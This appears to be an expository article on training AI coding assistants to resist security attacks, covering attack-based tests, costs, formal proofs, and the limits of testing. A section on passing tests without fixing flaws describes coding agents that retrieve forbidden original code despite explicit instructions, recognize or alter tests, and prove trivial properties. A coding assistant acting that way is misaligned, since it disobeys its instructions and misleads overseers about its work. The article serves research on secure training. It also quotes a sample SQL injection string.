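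The gain may also be partly specific to these attacks. Writing new attacks at every step would have taken a lot of compute, so an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a fixed set for each task before training. Le and colleagues acknowledge that reusing these attacks may encourage the model being trained to specialize. The held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the model would avoid types of flaw it had never trained on.

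FALCON's feedback helped less in large projects. On SusVibes, agents got up to five rounds of attacks and repairs but no training. The share of tasks they completed securely rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points, for example from 20.3% to 25.3% for GPT-5.4.

### Tests from old security fixes

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its attacks on past vulnerabilities in real software. The researchers found 679 features, across 344 projects, where maintainers had fixed a vulnerability. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning the flaw. An AI model that knew about the flaw wrote the security tests. The researchers kept a set of tests only if at least one of them failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

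This is a promising source of tests for code like the invoice page. If a maintainer once added a missing ownership check, the fix shows what the rule is, and a test can enforce it. The agent may be able to work out the same rule from the rest of the project.

For some of these features, the maintainers had written security tests of their own. The researchers compared both kinds of test on 2,450 working solutions:

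| | Vulnerable solutions rejected | Secure solutions rejected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' tests | 98.3% | 16.7% | +81.6 |
| AI-written tests | 98.6% | 2.8% | +95.8 |

The maintainers' tests often passed only if the code matched a detail of the original fix. For instance, a test might fail a program for refusing an unauthorized visitor's request instead of redirecting the visitor, though refusing is just as safe. The AI-written tests mostly checked that the attack had no effect, as the invoice test above does by looking for Birch Dental's name.

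The high detection rates need some qualification because the researchers assumed the tests were right whenever both sets gave the same result, which happened for 93% of the solutions. Code with a flaw that both sets missed therefore counted as secure.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on another model's solutions that had passed both the functional and the security tests.

| Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes: works | Works and is secure | JavaScript and TypeScript: works | Works and is secure |
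|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Trained with maintainers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Trained with AI-written tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Most of the gain came from writing more features that worked. On SusVibes, the secure share of working features rose only from 16% to 21%. Wang and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on solutions selected for function alone, so it's unclear how much the security tests contributed. AI-written tests beat maintainers' tests by only two tasks in each "works and is secure" column, and the AI-written tests covered more training tasks. Wang and colleagues leave using the tests as a reward in reinforcement learning for future work.

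### Attackers that learn alongside the coder

A fixed set of attacks gets less useful as the assistant learns to write code that withstands them. An attacker trained alongside the assistant could keep finding new weaknesses.

Researchers have tried this for ordinary bugs. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests, rewarding the coder for passing tests and the tester for exposing defects. It uses two models because a single model could cheat by writing trivial tests for itself. The resulting coder matched or beat models trained on human-annotated tests. In *ATGen* (2025), a coder also learned more from an adversarially trained test writer than from ordinary ones.

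Neither experiment looked for vulnerabilities. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did train an attacker on real exploits, including some against business logic, but its opponent was a model that reviews code rather than writes it.

Evidence on flaw types left out of training is also indirect. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) reports that a self-play method left fewer vulnerabilities of these types than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the results were graded with CodeQL, so they don't show whether the code would withstand attacks.

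### Why there are so few experiments

One obstacle is building environments in which to run the attacks. A unit test for a single function needs little preparation, but an attack on a web application needs a running server, a database, user accounts and records to steal. *CyberForge* (2026) plants vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects and confirms them with working attacks. It notes that security training has lacked the large collections of runnable projects that helped ordinary coding agents.

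AI models are greatly reducing the human work needed to build applications with tests and attacks. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 invented web applications in the style of BaxBench and wrote the functional tests and attacks. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of the application and fails against a secure one. Each application took about two hours to generate and cost $3.90 in model fees. A person then spent 15 minutes checking it, compared with three hours to build one by hand. At those rates, 1,000 applications would cost $3,900 in model fees and take 250 hours to check.

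Running the attacks also takes computing time. With Le and colleagues' settings (655 tasks, eight attempts each, 50 passes through the data), a training run would produce about 262,000 programs. If each program faced ten attack scripts and each script took a second, one processor would need about 30 days to run all 2.6 million, although many can run at once. Testing whole web applications would take longer because each one has to start up first.

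Success can also be too rare to learn from. The original Qwen3.5-4B completed 2.1% of SusVibes tasks securely. If every attempt had that chance of success, and only a working and secure program earned a reward, about 84% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. Those groups would give GRPO no training signal. Giving separate credit for working code helps, as does fine-tuning on good solutions first.

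### What attacks miss

A program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Suppose the assistant still pastes the name into the query but rejects any name that contains the word TRUE. The program now passes the exploit test above, but entering `' OR 1=1; --` as the name still returns the whole table.

Experts' tests have gaps like this too. When von Arx and colleagues ran their new attacks on solutions to the original BaxBench tasks, the attacks flagged more than twice as many solutions as the experts' attacks had. A manual check of all 71 new attacks found only one unsound, so most of the extra findings are probably real. But the new attacks missed 164 solutions that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

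Tests for the same type of flaw can differ from task to task. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) pooled the attack inputs from all tasks that shared a type of flaw, applied the strictest existing standard for success, and inspected by hand whatever the revised tests caught.

Some flaws barely affect what a program does in a short test. A password-reset code from a predictable random number generator looks just like one from a secure generator, so *SeCodePLT* uses a rule to check the code itself for some flaws of this kind. Timing leaks are also hard to catch. If a program compares a guess with a secret key one character at a time and stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first characters are correct. Measuring that delay may take thousands of attempts on a machine running little else.

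Logging flaws are easier to test for, provided the test reads the log. CWEval's tests do, and they confirm that log injection is a real weakness of current models, not just an artifact of Veracode's analyzer. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, nearly all the working programs for these tasks were vulnerable, whichever model wrote them. Log injection is therefore an obvious target for training, but secure attempts will be rare. If all eight attempts in a group have the flaw, they all get the same security reward, and the model learns nothing from it about avoiding the flaw.

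A test can't detect broken access rules or design errors without a specification. For example, an attacker model can try to open invoice 1042 from Ana's account, but it can't determine whether the response is a violation unless the coding request or the project states who may read what. No reliable figure exists for how often AI-written applications have these flaws, although several recent cases on Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar involved them.

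### Passing the tests without fixing the flaw

A lookup that rejects the word TRUE could be an honest mistake, but training would reward it either way. An assistant that can read or change the tests has easier ways to pass them, such as recognizing their inputs or altering the checks.

Agents can also look up the answer. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs on SusVibes in which agents had internet access and the project's full history but were explicitly told not to retrieve the original code. Agents retrieved it in 16% of runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. Hiding only the commits that contained the answer didn't stop them, so the researchers deleted the entire history from their own training tasks.

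The usual defense is to hide and vary the tests. *One to More, More to One* (2026) adds the tests only after the agent has finished and runs the submitted code again in a fresh environment, so leftover changes can't affect the result. For the user lookup, a developer could draw from many injection strings and change the users in the table each time. Keeping a separate set of attacks that never contributes to the reward also helps. If the assistant improves only against the training attacks, it is learning to pass those particular tests.

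However, hidden tests aren't necessarily thorough. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) includes 32 training projects with read-only tests, isolated processes and clean workspaces. The projects remain open to reward hacking because each tests only two or three cases. Adding tests is also risky because a bad test penalizes correct code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes six new tests that the audit's judge had endorsed as blocking a cheat, but that also rejected the reference solution.

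### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. The developer states a property in mathematical terms, and a program checks that the code always satisfies it. For the user lookup, a suitable property is that the name never changes the text of the query:

for all names a and b, query(a) = query(b)

The parameterized version satisfies this because its query is a fixed string. The pasted version doesn't, because any two different names produce different queries. A filter that rejects the word TRUE wouldn't help, since the remaining names would still change the query.

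Formal methods can handle large numbers of programs when the property is general. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a study that applied formal verification to 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62% of the programs vulnerable. That study only measured existing models, and none of the training experiments described here used proof as a reward.

For the invoice page, the property has to include the company's rule:

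for every customer c and invoice n, if the page shows n to c, then owner(n) = c

A proof of this would rule out Ana's attack for every invoice number. It would still assume that the login system identifies Ana correctly, that the database records the right owner, and that the database software and compiler work as documented. It also wouldn't cover anything the mathematical model leaves out, such as the page's response time.

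A page that always returns "Not found" satisfies the property too, so the developer also has to require that customers can open their own invoices. If the assistant writes the property as well as the code, it can earn the reward by proving something easier that was already true of the original page, such as that nobody sees an invoice without logging in.
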